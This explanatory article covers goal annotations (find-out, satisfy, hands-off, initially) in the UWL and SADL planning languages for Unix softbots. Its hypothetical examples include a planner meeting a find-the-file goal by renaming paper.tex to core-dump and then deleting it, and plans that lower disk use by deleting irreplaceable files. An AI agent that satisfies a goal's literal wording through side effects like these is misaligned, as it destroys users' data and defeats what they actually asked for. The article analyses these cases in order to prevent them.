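# Find-out, satisfy and hands-off goals in the UWL and SADL planning languages

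## Software agents that plan with incomplete information

UWL and SADL are formal languages for describing what a user wants from a planning program and what each command available to the program does. Researchers at the University of Washington designed them in the 1990s for softbots, software agents that carry out requests by issuing Unix and Internet commands. In both languages, a goal carries a keyword, called an annotation, that specifies whether the agent may bring a condition about, must only learn whether it holds, or must leave it alone. Earlier planning languages had no such keywords and had little need for them.

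The annotations are meant to prevent a planner from meeting a goal in a way the user did not intend. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal illustrate the problem in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, circulated from November 1992 and published in shortened form in 1994, with Rodney, their softbot for Unix. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find a file named core-dump. (A core dump is a copy of a program's memory that Unix writes to disk when the program crashes.) The planner represents the request as the condition `(name ?file core-dump)`, which means that some file, `?file`, has the name core-dump. The user presumably expects Rodney to list the contents of directories until it finds that name. But Rodney can also rename files with the `mv` command. If it renames a file it already has on record, such as paper.tex, to core-dump, then a file of that name exists and Rodney knows which file it is, so the planner has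 met the goal as written.

Renaming the paper would by itself be only a nuisance, but people often look for core dumps in order to delete them. If the next step of the plan is to delete the file named core-dump, Rodney will delete the paper.

Etzioni and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and do not report that Rodney ever did it. They trace the fault to a problem that is not limited to file names. The user's request contains a definite description, a phrase meant to pick out one particular object, and the agent has changed the world so that a different object fits the description. The agent should instead scan the world and leave the relevant properties alone until it finds the right object. UWL's remedy is to mark the goal find-out, which roughly means that the agent must determine the condition's value without changing it. Its other two goal annotations are satisfy, which permits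 any means, and hands-off, which forbids changing the condition at all.

In the story, the command works, Rodney's information about paper.tex is correct, and the plan achieves its goal. A planner can arrive at such a plan because of how planners generally build plans and what happens to that method when the agent's information is incomplete.

### Softbots and Rodney

A softbot, short for software robot, is an agent whose whole environment is software. Its effectors, the counterpart of a robot's arm, are commands that change that environment, such as `mv` or `compress`. Its sensors are commands that only report on the environment, such as `pwd`, which prints the current directory, and `ls`, which lists files. The Washington group worked with softbots because software experiments are cheap and avoid problems such as noisy cameras, and because an operating system that people use every day is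 a real environment, unlike a simulated table with toy blocks.

A softbot takes a goal from the user and composes its own sequence of commands, instead of following steps written in advance as a shell script does. It runs the commands and tries to recover when one fails. Etzioni and colleagues gave Rodney tasks such as displaying any new bulletin-board post that contains the word "bicycle", keeping every file in a shared directory readable by the group, and compressing, at midnight, all files over ten megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. The last task resembles the core-dump request, because Rodney must find the files that fit a description before acting on them. It must not make other files fit the description, for example by padding small ones until they pass ten megabytes.

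Rodney has four parts. A goal manager takes the user's task and calls the planner, which works out the commands. An executor passes the commands to the Unix shell and interprets the output. A model manager stores Rodney's current information about the world and descriptions of the commands. The core-dump mistake arises in those descriptions and in the planner that reads them.

### How a classical planner builds a plan

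A classical planner takes a description of the world's initial state, a description of the goal, and a list of operators. It returns a sequence of actions that makes the goal true when carried out from that state.

An operator is the planner's description of one command. Its preconditions must hold before the command can run, and its effects hold afterwards. For example, an operator for `lpr`, the Unix command that prints a file, might have as preconditions that the file is readable and that the softbot's current directory contains it. Its effect might be that the file has gone to the printer. Conditions like these concern fluents, which are properties or relations whose values can change over time. A file's name and the softbot's current directory are both fluents.

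Many planners, including those in the softbot project, work backwards. The planner keeps a list of open goals, which are conditions that nothing in the plan yet supplies. It picks one and looks for something that supplies it, which may be a fact in the starting state, an effect of a step already in the plan, or an effect of a new step. If it adds a new step, that step's preconditions join the list. Planning ends when the list is empty and no step interferes with another. When the planner has several choices, it tries one, and if that fails, it backtracks and tries another.

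For example, a user wants to print paper.tex, which is in the directory /papers, and notes.tex, which is in /tex. To print paper.tex, the planner adds the step `lpr paper.tex`. This step has two preconditions. The file must be readable, which is true of both files in the starting state, and the current directory must be /papers. The second precondition is an open goal, which the planner closes by adding `cd /papers` to change the current directory. It adds `lpr notes.tex` and `cd /tex` for the second file in the same way. The plan now has four steps, and the only ordering constraint so far is that each `cd` comes before its own `lpr`.

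That is not enough, because a softbot has only one current directory at a time. If `cd /tex` runs after `cd /papers` but before `lpr paper.tex`, the print command looks for the paper in the wrong directory. Planners of this family guard against this with causal links. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* defines a causal link as a record of the planner's commitment to achieve a given condition through a given effect of a given action. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) writes it as a triple of the step that produces the condition, the condition itself, and the step that consumes it. In the printing plan, one such link runs from `cd /papers` to `lpr paper.tex`, with the condition that the current directory is /papers.

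A step threatens a link if it could make the link's condition false and could run between the producer and the consumer. Here `cd /tex` threatens the link just described. The planner can remove the threat by ordering the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer. If it puts `cd /tex` after `lpr paper.tex`, the softbot prints the paper, changes directory, and prints the notes, and neither link is threatened. If it instead puts `cd /tex` before `cd /papers`, then `cd /papers` threatens the link between `cd /tex` and `lpr notes.tex`, and the planner has to order `cd /papers` after the notes are printed.

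This procedure tests whether a step can supply a goal by matching, so the step must have an effect of the same form as the goal. The link protects the condition only from the moment the producer has supplied it. In its basic form, the method places no constraint on the fluent's value before that moment or on whether the producer changed it. This suits the goal of printing a file, since it makes no difference whether the softbot was already in /papers or had to go there.

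### Why the closed world assumption leaves nothing to find out

Classical planners could ignore this because they started from complete and correct information. A list of every truth and every falsehood about a world would be endless, so a complete description usually lists only the truths. Anything not listed is assumed to be false, which is called the closed world assumption.

Under that assumption, if the planner's model lists a file named core-dump, the starting state already satisfies the core-dump request and the planner doesn't need to add any steps. If the model lists no such file, none exists, and the planner can satisfy the request only by changing something. Sensing commands would be pointless, since they could only return what the model already contains. A goal could only require that some condition be true at the end.

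The backward procedure allows a classical planner to rename paper.tex even when the model already lists a core-dump, because the planner can always add a new step. But the resulting plan would be longer than necessary. A person who only wants to know whether a core-dump exists can look it up in the model without calling the planner. With complete information, all such questions can be answered from the model, so the planner receives only tasks.

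A file system breaks this arrangement in two ways. It is too large for any agent to describe in full. Etzioni and colleagues point out that no agent knows the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach through the Internet. The file system also keeps changing as other users log in and out and rename or delete files, so correct records become outdated. If Rodney's model contains no file named core-dump, the file may not exist, or Rodney may not yet have looked in the right directory. An agent that assumed the first explanation would tell the user that the file does not exist.

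The same difficulty arises when a request describes a person. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) discusses a request to send some budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU". The Internet Softbot, which added facilities such as `ftp` and `netfind` to the Unix commands, might have only one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University on record, but it cannot conclude that there are no others. It first has to run `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which returns all the Mitchells there, and ask the user to choose if there are several.

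Incomplete information also causes problems for goals about all the members of a class. In *The XII Planner*, Weld, Golden and Etzioni give the example of write-protecting every file in the directory /tex. A classical planner replaces this goal with a separate goal for each file on its list. When the list may be incomplete, achieving those goals doesn't guarantee that every file in the directory is protected.

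The softbot planners therefore replaced the closed world assumption with the open world assumption, under which a fact missing from the model is unknown until the agent has some reason to call it true or false. UWL gives each proposition one of three truth values: true, false or unknown. Until the agent runs `ls -a` in /tex, for example, it can't tell whether a file missing from its model exists. The command lists every file in that directory, so the agent can then conclude that any file not listed is not there. Golden and colleagues call a record of such knowledge local closed world information.

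### Why any matching effect counts

Once the model can have gaps, filling them becomes part of the planner's work. A planner can prepare a conditional plan with a branch for every possible state of affairs. It can assume an answer and replan if the assumption fails. Or it can alternate between planning and acting, running a sensing command whenever it needs the result to continue. Etzioni and colleagues chose the last approach for Rodney. Conditional plans are hard to write when the agent cannot list the possibilities beforehand. For example, it is hard to map out in advance the `cd` and `ls` commands needed to search an unfamiliar machine. Assumptions are reasonable for some things, such as whether a file has the right protection, but assuming the answer seems wrong when the user has asked where a file is.

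Whichever method a planner uses, it must reason about sensing commands much as it does about other commands, because sensing commands also have preconditions. Before running `ls`, the softbot must be in the right directory and have permission to read it, and meeting those conditions can take further steps. So `ls` needs its own operator, with effects that can match a goal, and the planner must represent the need for information as a goal from which it can work backwards.

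The core-dump mistake arises at this step. The goal `(name ?file core-dump)` is now on the list of open goals, and the planner looks for operators whose effects have that form. The operator for `ls` qualifies because running it reveals the names of files, and the operator for `mv` qualifies because running it gives a file a name. If the goal carries no further information and the matching test does not distinguish revealing a name from assigning one, either command closes the goal equally well, and the causal link is just as sound with `mv` as the producer.

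In one respect `mv` even looks like the better choice, because a sensing command can run perfectly and still not achieve what the goal requires. Etzioni and colleagues mention a softbot whose goal is to be in the root directory. It runs a sensing command in case it is already there, but if it is elsewhere, the command has not supported the goal and the planner must backtrack. A search for core-dump is likely to fail this way many times, once for each directory that does not hold the file. Renaming paper.tex works at the first attempt, so it suits a planner that favours short plans with guaranteed results.

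A planner that requires guarantees can go wrong even when it chooses a sensing command. In an example from Golden, the command `ls /papers` returns information about the file aips.tex only if that file is in /papers. A planner that must guarantee in advance that the command will succeed can do so by moving aips.tex into /papers. The listing will then include the file, but as Golden remarks, this "misses the point" if the aim was to find it. Requiring the last step of a search to be a sensing command would not rule out this plan, because the unwanted change is made earlier, to satisfy a precondition of that command.

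Soundness, the usual standard for a planner, does not rule out the renaming plan. It requires only that every plan the planner returns is guaranteed to achieve the goal, given the planner's assumptions, and the renaming plan meets that requirement. Etzioni and Weld make the general point with a request to bring disk use below 90 per cent. Many plans achieve that, including one that deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up. The two cases call for different remedies. The user who complains about a full disk wants disk use to change and objects only to what the agent destroyed along the way, whereas the user who asks for core-dump does not want any file's name to change, even though the goal is about a file's name. Find-out addresses the core-dump case. In the disk case, the user needs a way to forbid changes to other fluents, which is the purpose of hands-off.

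### From UWL to PUCCINI

The Internet Softbots project began in the autumn of 1991. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL and a planner for it, SENSP, which could prepare branching plans for different sensing results. Rodney used UWL with a different planner, a modified version of the existing SNLP algorithm that could execute steps in the middle of planning. By the time of the published report, the group had described more than forty Unix commands in UWL. In 1994 Golden, Etzioni and Weld presented XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information"), which extended UCPOP, a more expressive planner from the same university, to work without the closed world assumption. XII's operators still used satisfy and find-out.

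*Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) presented SADL, the Sensory Action Description Language. SADL builds on UWL and on ADL, an older language for actions whose effects depend on circumstances. It kept satisfy and hands-off but replaced find-out with an annotation called "initially", for goals about the value a condition had when the user gave the goal. The XII planner developed into PUCCINI, the planner for SADL that Golden described in 1998.

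## The annotations UWL puts on effects and goals

UWL has two sets of annotations. The keywords `cause` and `observe` go on an operator's effects and distinguish changing the world from learning about it. The keywords `satisfy`, `find-out` and `hands-off` go on goals, including preconditions that become goals during planning, and limit how the planner may handle them. Oren Etzioni, Steve Hanks, Daniel Weld, Denise Draper, Neal Lesh and Mike Williamson formally defined the language's syntax and semantics in a 1992 paper for KR, a conference on knowledge representation. The definitions here rest on their later descriptions, mainly the informal one in the report on Rodney.

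### A limited language instead of a logic of knowledge

Researchers already had formal theories of what an agent knows when the Washington group designed UWL. The earliest formal treatment of sensing actions that Son and Baral (2001) know of is Robert Moore's dissertation, which used possible worlds. This approach represents an agent's knowledge as a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be, and the agent knows a proposition if it is true in all of them.

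Suppose a softbot knows that notes.tex is in either /tex or /papers. Some of its possible worlds have the file in /tex and the rest have it in /papers. If the softbot lists /tex and the file isn't there, it discards every world that has the file in /tex. In all the remaining worlds, the file is in /papers, so the softbot knows where the file is without having listed /papers.

Theories of this kind can also describe what an agent must know before it can act. Golden explains one of Moore's requirements with the example of a safe. An agent can follow the instruction "dial 31-24-15", but it can't follow "dial the safe's combination" unless it knows the combination. Leora Morgenstern later extended Moore's framework to several agents that reason about one another's knowledge.

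In the report on Rodney, Etzioni and colleagues say they did not adopt such a theory because highly expressive logics of knowledge and belief had not led to planning algorithms or working planners, and because the group wanted a planner that could run on Unix. They chose a less expressive language that was easier to plan with.

Planning with possible worlds is hard because the number of worlds doubles with each independent yes-or-no fact the softbot doesn't know. Twenty such facts give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible worlds. A file system contains far more than twenty unknown facts, so a program could not list all the worlds. UWL instead gives each proposition its own truth value, so twenty unknown facts need at most twenty entries.

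The simpler record can represent less than a set of possible worlds can. With only a truth value for each proposition, the softbot in the notes.tex example marks the file's being in /tex and its being in /papers as "unknown", but cannot record that one of the two must be true. If it lists /tex and the file isn't there, the proposition about /papers stays unknown, so the softbot has to list /papers as well. This is a reasonable limitation for an agent that can run `ls` with little effort.

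### Three truth values

UWL represents a proposition as a pair of its content and its truth value. For example, `((current.directory rodney dir1) . t)` means that Rodney's current directory is dir1. The letters T, F and U stand for true, false and unknown. In the report's definition, a proposition has the value U if the initial state does not mention it and no later step of the plan has changed it.

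U describes the planner's information, not a third state of the world. A file either is or is not in /tex, whatever the softbot's model contains. A goal with the value `t` can therefore remain open even when its condition already holds. If notes.tex is readable but the softbot has no record of its permissions, the softbot still has to check them or set them. Golden states explicitly that the corresponding goal in SADL, UWL's successor, requires the condition to be true and the agent to know that it is true by the end of the plan.

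Once absence from the model no longer means falsehood, the softbot needs another way to represent what is false. XII, the planner that Golden and colleagues described in 1994, stores true and false facts explicitly in a database. To find a proposition's truth value, it first looks there. If the proposition is missing, XII checks whether its local closed world information covers it. If it does, the proposition is false; otherwise, it is unknown.

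### Effects that change the world and effects that report on it

UWL marks an effect `cause` if the command changes the world and `observe` if the command only changes the planner's information. Cause effects correspond to the additions and deletions of STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 in which each action adds some facts to the description of the world and removes others. Observe effects have no counterpart in STRIPS. An operator for `mv` would have a cause effect on a file's name, and an operator for `ls` would have an observe effect on the names of the files it lists. The annotations let the planner distinguish these two effects, which concern the same fluent.

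Cause effects also change what the agent knows. After Rodney renames a file, it knows the new name without looking. Golden and colleagues give the example of a softbot that deletes all the files in /tex and then has complete information about the directory's contents, even if it never knew what the files were.

A cause effect can also remove knowledge. Compressing a file changes its length to a number that the softbot can't predict, so the XII operator for `compress` contains the effect `(cause (length ?f ?l) U)`. The compressed file has a definite length, but the softbot won't know it until it measures the file again. Observing a file's length never removes knowledge in this way. In XII, observations can only add local closed world information, while causal effects can add or destroy it.

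An agent can learn something by making it true, so a goal of knowing a condition does not by itself rule out changing it. For example, if Rodney renames paper.tex to core-dump, it then knows of a file named core-dump. The same problem would arise in a full logic of knowledge if the goal specified only what the agent knows at the end. The goal must also restrict how the agent gets that knowledge or specify which moment the knowledge is about.

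### Run-time variables

A planner can predict the effect of renaming a file with `mv`, because it chooses the new name itself, but not the result of `wc`, the Unix command that counts the characters, words and lines in a file. It can predict only that it will have the counts after the command runs. UWL represents such a result with a run-time variable, written with an exclamation mark, whose value becomes available when the command runs. Ordinary variables, written with a question mark, stand for values that the planner fills in as it builds the plan, such as the file to count.

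Run-time variables appear in two positions in observe effects because a softbot can learn two kinds of thing. One is whether a particular proposition is true. The effect then has the general form `(observe ((P c) . !v))`, where the property `P` and the object `c` are already fixed and only the truth value `!v` is missing. For example, the `ping` command tests whether a machine responds over the network. Golden uses the example `ping twain`, which reports whether the machine named twain is alive. In UWL's notation, its effect would be `(observe ((machine.alive twain) . !tv))`.

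The softbot can also learn which object has a property, through an effect of the form `(observe ((P !x) . t))`. Here the truth value is fixed at true and the object `!x` is unknown. For example, `wc` has the effect `(observe ((character.count ?file !char) . t))`. The file is certain to have some number of characters, and `!char` will hold that number. The planner can't determine beforehand whether this will be the desired number, so a search for a file of a certain length may need many runs of `wc`.

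A later step can use the value. If a plan contains `ls` followed by a command that prints the file `!f`, the planner can order the two steps before it knows which file `!f` will be, but it cannot run the print command until `ls` has supplied the value. A truth value can also decide which step comes next. In Son and Baral's plan for getting through a door that may be locked, the agent checks the lock, pushes the door if it is unlocked, and otherwise flips the lock before pushing. The result of the check corresponds to `!v`.

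Some commands return many objects. In Rodney, `ls` returns the set of objects in the current directory, and the goal manager, which passes tasks to the planner, handles the set. If a goal contains a variable that stands for a set of files, the goal manager sends the planner the same goal once for each file. When a command reveals several possible values for a variable during planning, Rodney continues with one and can come back to the others if the plan fails.

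XII represents the set of files within the operator itself. Its `ls` operator has an effect that applies to every file `!f` in the directory, and the planner learns a path `!p` and a name `!n` for each one. A separate function converts the text that Unix prints into values for these variables, so the planner can reason about what `ls` will reveal without handling the layout of the output.

### What each goal annotation permits

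A `satisfy` goal is the closest thing UWL has to an ordinary planning goal. Whether the goal comes from the user or from an operator's precondition, the planner can achieve it with either a cause effect or an observe effect. If the goal is `(satisfy ((protection ?file readable) . t))`, the softbot may check the file's permissions and find that it can already read the file, or it may change the permissions with `chmod`.

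The goal `(find-out (P . t))` requires the softbot to determine that `P` is true, in the words of Etzioni and colleagues, "without changing P's state in the process". Rodney typically ensures this by using only observe effects to achieve find-out goals. Both `mv` and `ls` have effects that match the core-dump goal, and the planner can reject `mv` and keep `ls` only because the effects are annotated with `cause` and `observe`.

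The `t` in `(find-out (P . t))` makes the goal a request to establish that `P` is true, so learning that `P` is false does not achieve it. If the softbot lists a directory and finds no core-dump there, the goal is still open and the softbot must look elsewhere. A request to learn whether `P` is true, with either answer acceptable, needs a variable in place of `t`. Golden writes such a goal in SADL to ask whether the file myfile is in the directory tex.

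A softbot's model may already contain the answer to a find-out goal. If it has a record of a file named core-dump, Rodney's planner can link the goal to that record, and no sensing command is necessary.

A `hands-off` goal forbids change and does not ask for any information. The goal `(hands-off (P . t))` requires that the plan do nothing to change the state of `P`. To stop Rodney from deleting files, a user can add this goal:

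`(hands-off ((isa file.object ?file) . t))`

Here `?file` covers all files, because the goal is to protect them all. In the core-dump goal, `?file` stands for some file that the softbot has to identify. An empty plan achieves the hands-off goal because it changes nothing, but it achieves a find-out goal only if the softbot already has the information.

A user can attach hands-off to a fluent with or without a find-out goal on the same fluent. If both are present, the softbot must learn the fluent's value and must not change it anywhere in the plan.

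### The operator for `wc`

The annotations also appear on operator preconditions. The report on Rodney gives the full operator for `wc`, which has both find-out and satisfy preconditions. The table lists its six preconditions, all with the truth value `t`.

| Condition | Annotation | What must hold when the softbot runs `wc` |
|---|---|---|
| `(isa file.object ?file)` | find-out | `?file` is a file |
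| `(isa directory.object ?dir)` | find-out | `?dir` is a directory |
| `(name ?file ?name)` | find-out | the file has the name `?name` |
| `(parent.directory ?file ?dir)` | find-out | the file is in `?dir` |
| `(protection ?file readable)` | satisfy | the softbot can read the file |
| `(current.directory softbot ?dir)` | satisfy | the softbot is in `?dir` |

The variable `?file` stands for the file itself, and its name is a separate fluent. This is useful because a file can keep its identity when its name changes, and because two directories can each contain a file named notes.tex. The softbot must know the file's name to run `wc` on it, because the shell command includes the name.

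If the annotation on the name were satisfy, the softbot could rename a file to make the condition true. Suppose the user wants the word count of report.tex, and Rodney has only notes.tex on record. Rodney could rename notes.tex to report.tex, and the `wc` command would then run without an error but count the words in the wrong file. With the find-out annotation, Rodney must look for report.tex instead.

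Both directory conditions contain `?dir`, so the file must be in the softbot's current directory. If the file is in /papers and the softbot is in /tex, the softbot could go to /papers with `cd` or move the file to /tex with `mv`. The annotations rule out `mv`, because the file's directory is a find-out condition and the softbot must leave it as it is. The softbot may change its own directory, which is a satisfy condition, so the plan is `cd /papers` followed by `wc`.

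The condition on permissions is annotated `satisfy` because whether the file is readable does not help identify it. If the softbot can't read the file but has the right to change its permissions, it may do so, even though the user may not have asked for that change.

The `ls` operator in XII follows the same pattern. The softbot must find out the path of the directory it will list. It may use any means to make the directory readable, make it the current directory, and get the C shell (a Unix command interpreter) running. In both operators, the conditions that identify the command's object are find-out, and those that prepare the softbot or the object are satisfy.

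The operator for `wc` has three effects:

- `(observe ((character.count ?file !char) . t))`
- `(observe ((word.count ?file !word) . t))`
- `(observe ((line.count ?file !line) . t))`

All three are observe effects, so under this operator, running `wc` changes nothing outside the softbot. A goal to find out the number of words in paper.tex matches the effect on the word count. If the command returns 42, the softbot records 42 as the word count. The XII planner also has a rule that each file has only one word count, so it can treat every other count for paper.tex as false instead of unknown.

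The user's find-out goal about the word count determines what the softbot must learn, and the find-out preconditions about the file's identity prevent it from learning the word count of the wrong file. A softbot that renamed a file to meet those preconditions would give a wrong answer, even if it used only observe effects for the word count.

### Descriptions that must pick out an existing object

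Etzioni and colleagues conclude from the core-dump example that when a definite description is meant to identify a particular object, it is a mistake to make another object fit it. The `wc` operator applies this principle.

The condition alone does not show whether someone is using it to identify an object. Golden gives the SADL goal `satisfy(in.dir(f, tex))`, which requires at least one file to be in the directory tex. If the directory is empty, creating a file there or moving one into it satisfies the goal. This goal has the same logical form as the core-dump request, since each requires that some file have a certain property. But in the core-dump case the user has a file in mind or wants to learn whether one exists, while any file will do for the directory goal.

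The annotation supplies the information that the formula leaves out, so whoever writes the goal must choose correctly between find-out and satisfy. If the user, or an interface that translates the user's request, writes satisfy where find-out was intended, UWL gives the planner no reason to reject the renaming plan. Whoever writes the operator for `wc` must also choose the right annotation. If that person had put satisfy on the file's directory, the softbot could have moved files to count their words, and every plan that used `wc` would have been open to the same mistake.

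Rodney also separates identifying an object from acting on it at a higher level, in the tasks its goal manager reads. These tasks are written in the Rodney Action Language (RAL). The `select` part of a task determines which objects the task applies to, and the other part gives the action to perform on them. For example, one RAL task selects files named "to-print" and then prints them. The softbot selects the files before it starts the action, so it excludes any file that meets the description only later, as a result of the action.

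Find-out is still needed despite the separation. The softbot may need a plan to discover which files meet the description, and that plan could change the wrong fluent if its goals were satisfy goals. But the separation does show that the description was meant to be resolved before the object is changed.

### When find-out forbids a change

Etzioni and colleagues describe their definition of find-out as only roughly right and refer readers to the 1992 paper for the exact semantics. The phrase "in the process" in the informal version leaves it unclear whether the ban on changing a fluent covers the period before the softbot observes it, the period after, or the whole plan.

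Consider a user who wants to know the length of notes.tex and also wants it compressed. The request contains two goals:

- `(find-out ((length notes.tex ?l) . t))`
- `(satisfy ((compressed notes.tex) . t))`

The softbot can use `ls -la` to observe the length and `compress` to shrink the file. Compressing the file changes its length, so the order of the steps matters. The table shows which plans each reading of find-out allows.

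| Period in which the length must not change | Measure, then compress | Compress, then measure |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to the observation | allowed | forbidden |
| From the observation to the end of the plan | forbidden | allowed |
| Throughout the plan | forbidden | forbidden |

The readings lead to different results. If compression shrinks the file from 40,000 characters to 15,000, a softbot that measures first will report 40,000 and one that compresses first will report 15,000. If the ban lasts throughout the plan, the softbot can't do what the user asked, even though each half of the request is easy.

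Rodney's usual practice of supporting find-out goals with observe effects allows both plans, because in each the softbot learns the length from an observe effect of `ls -la`. The practice restricts which effect supplies the answer but leaves the other steps unrestricted. It therefore also allows the plan that moves aips.tex into /papers before listing that directory.

Ordinary causal links would not solve the problem either, since they protect a condition only after a step has supplied it. If the user needs the length at the end of the plan, the link runs from `ls -la` to the end, and `compress` threatens the link if it falls between those two points. A planner can remove the threat in the standard way, by putting `compress` before `ls -la`. The plan then has no conflicts, but the softbot reports the compressed length, which is the wrong answer if the user wanted the length the file had when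 they asked.

Other remarks in the report support a ban that ends with the observation. According to the report, the softbot should leave the relevant properties alone *until* it finds the desired object. This would allow the softbot to find a core dump and delete it in one plan. A ban on changing the file's name throughout the plan would prevent that if the operator for `rm` lists the loss of the name among its effects, since a deleted file no longer has a name.

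A more direct example is one of the RAL tasks in the report, which selects Lisp files that contain the string `*dc*` and replaces that string with `*plan*`. When the softbot finishes, the files no longer fit the description it used to find them. The user wants this result, but any rule that protected the description to the end would forbid it.

The existence of hands-off is a further reason to doubt that find-out protects a fluent throughout the plan. If find-out did, adding a hands-off goal for the same fluent would have no effect. This isn't conclusive, because hands-off would still be useful for fluents whose values the user does not need to know.

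The preconditions of `wc`, however, do not fit a ban on changes that begins with the user's request. Suppose a user asks the softbot to move notes.tex from /tex to /papers and then count its words. `wc` requires the softbot to find out which directory contains the file. If find-out prohibits any change to the directory since the request, the softbot can't use `wc` on the file it has just moved. But the plan is fine, because the user asked for the move and the softbot has the right file.

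`wc` needs the file's directory at the moment the command runs. The softbot must know that directory, and it must not change between when the softbot learns it and when `wc` runs. It doesn't matter whether the file was in a different directory when the user made the request. It also should not matter that the softbot knows the directory because it moved the file there. If only an observe effect could support the precondition, the softbot would have to list /papers to confirm the result of its own `mv`. The report leaves some room here, since it describes Rodney as *typically* using observe effects for find-out goals but doesn't make this part of the definition.

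A user's request to identify a file and an operator's need for the file's current directory are therefore different uses of find-out. The relevant value for the request is usually the one the fluent had before the softbot did anything, while for the operator it is the value when the command runs. These values are the same if the plan doesn't change the fluent, as in the basic core-dump search, but differ when the plan has to both observe the fluent and change it. SADL's `initially` annotation specifies that the goal refers to the fluent's value at the time of the request.

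## Why SADL replaced find-out with a goal about the initial value

A find-out goal doesn't specify which moment's value the user wants to know. In SADL, Golden and Weld specify the time by annotating the goal with `initially` for the time of the request, `satisfy` for the end of the plan, or `hands-off` for the whole period between the two.

### What SADL takes from UWL and ADL

SADL keeps UWL's division of effects into `cause` and `observe`, its run-time variables, and its three truth values. For a goal to learn whether the file myfile is in the directory tex, UWL would pair the proposition with a variable, as in `((in.dir myfile tex) . ?v)`, while SADL puts the variable after a comma, as in `in.dir(myfile, tex), tv`. A SADL goal written without a truth value defaults to true.

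SADL's other source is ADL, the Action Description Language, which Edwin Pednault described in 1989 as a middle ground between STRIPS and the situation calculus. STRIPS is easy to plan with but can express much less than the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. The subtitle of Golden and Weld's paper, *The Middle Ground Revisited*, alludes to Pednault's.

ADL has effects that apply to every object of some kind and effects that occur only under certain conditions. Both help describe sensing commands, because what these commands reveal usually depends on the state of the world. The paper on PUCCINI contains a simplified operator for listing a directory `d`, whose only precondition is that the softbot is running the C shell. As in XII's `ls` operator, the effect covers every file `!f`: when `in.dir(!f, d)` is true, the softbot observes that fact and the file's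 path and name.

The condition after "when" describes which files the command reports on, and the softbot does not have to know beforehand whether a particular file meets that condition. Golden calls it a secondary precondition, to distinguish it from the primary preconditions that must hold before the command can run. A planner may establish the secondary precondition first to get a particular effect, but the operator doesn't require it to.

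### Why an information goal needs a time

*Acting on information* (Golden, 1999) states the argument for naming a time most directly. The paper is about ADLIM, a later language for commands that process the contents of files. It credits both the 1996 SADL paper and the PUCCINI paper with the point that information goals are "inherently temporal". It makes no sense to ask for a fluent's value without specifying when the agent should sample it, and the goal must also specify when the user wants the answer.

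Neither of Golden's two papers mentions find-out, but the argument applies to it. In the situation calculus, a situation is the state of the world at a given time, and every statement about a fluent must specify a situation. "The file is readable" is incomplete without "in situation *s*", because a file can be readable in one situation and not in the next. A find-out goal contains the fluent and a place for its truth value, but it doesn't specify a situation.

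An ordinary goal doesn't need an explicit time because everyone understands it to be about the end of the plan. If a user asks for a file to be readable, it doesn't matter whether the file was readable halfway through. Questions have no such default, so a user who asks for the length of notes.tex and also wants the file compressed may mean the length before or after compression.

UWL's informal definition of find-out only forbids the agent from changing the fluent "in the process" of learning its value. This ban doesn't determine which value the softbot should report unless the ban starts and ends at definite times.

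SADL's definitions provide the missing times. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the situation in which the user gives the goal, and *s*<sub>n</sub> the situation after the last action of the plan. The goals then amount to the following requirements:

- `satisfy(P)`: in *s*<sub>n</sub>, P is true and the agent knows it.
- `satisfy(P, tv)`: in *s*<sub>n</sub>, the agent knows whether P is true in *s*<sub>n</sub>.
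- `initially(P, tv)`: in *s*<sub>n</sub>, the agent knows whether P was true in *s*<sub>0</sub>.
- `hands-off(P)`: the agent does not change P between *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>n</sub>.

The second and third requirements have the same deadline for the answer and differ only in the situation that the answer describes. A user can't use these annotations to require the answer before the softbot starts changing things, since knowing it by the end of the plan is enough to satisfy the goal. The user also can't name an arbitrary moment in between, such as midnight. SADL covers only two of the many moments that a full temporal language could describe, and Golden calls this limited temporal quantification.

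### What `initially` rules out

An action that changes P can't achieve the goal `initially(P, tv)` because, as Golden explains, it "only obscures the initial value of P". But once the agent has determined the initial value, it may change P freely.

Changing P doesn't help, for two reasons that the core-dump request illustrates. In SADL the request becomes `initially(name(f, core-dump))`, so the softbot must identify a file `f` that had the name core-dump when the user asked. If it renames paper.tex to core-dump, it learns the file's new name but not what the file was called at the time of the request. The renaming also interferes with the search, because a later listing will contain the name core-dump whether or not a core dump was there before.

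Only an observation can supply information about the past. Golden states this principle when discussing verification links, which PUCCINI uses to check an assumption after acting on it. If a condition had to be true before the action ran, making it true afterwards is useless. The same reasoning applies to `initially`, which refers to the time of the request, so changing a value after that time can't satisfy the goal.

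Under `initially`, the softbot may find the core dump and then delete it in the same plan, because later changes to the file don't affect what its name was at the time of the request. For the same reason, `initially` also works for Rodney's task of replacing a string in the Lisp files that contain it.

The rule that an action changing P can't achieve the goal is slightly stricter than the definition. Suppose a command toggles a setting between on and off. A softbot that runs the command once and then observes "on" can work out that the setting was off at the start. It then knows the initial value, as the definition requires, even though it changed the fluent before looking at it. This works because the new value depends on the old one. A planner that follows the rule will miss this plan. The loss is small because the softbot could have looked before running the command, and the rule never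 leads the planner to a wrong answer.

Changes by other people are a more serious problem. The softbot observes the fluent some time after the request, perhaps after searching several directories. If another user renames the file in the meantime, the softbot will mistake the new name for the initial one. PUCCINI requires that the agent itself has not changed the condition in the interim, which is sufficient only if nobody else has changed it either. Golden's formal account of ADLIM makes a similar assumption explicit by attributing every change in the world to an action the agent executes. This assumption doesn't hold in a shared file system, so an `initially` goal protects the answer only from the softbot's own actions.

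### Finding paper.tex and renaming it to kr.tex

Golden's main example of what `initially` adds is the request to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it to kr.tex. He gives the request in English and says that most planners cannot express it. In SADL's notation, it could be the conjunction of two goals:

- `initially(name(f, paper.tex))`
- `satisfy(name(f, kr.tex))`

The variable `f` is the same in both goals, so the file that ends up with the new name must be the one that had the old name at the start. This request is awkward to express in other languages because a file has only one name at a time. If both goals used `satisfy`, the file would need to be named paper.tex and kr.tex at once, which no plan could achieve.

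A planner with complete information would not need the first goal, since it could look up the file in its model. A softbot may have to search for the file by name and then change that name.

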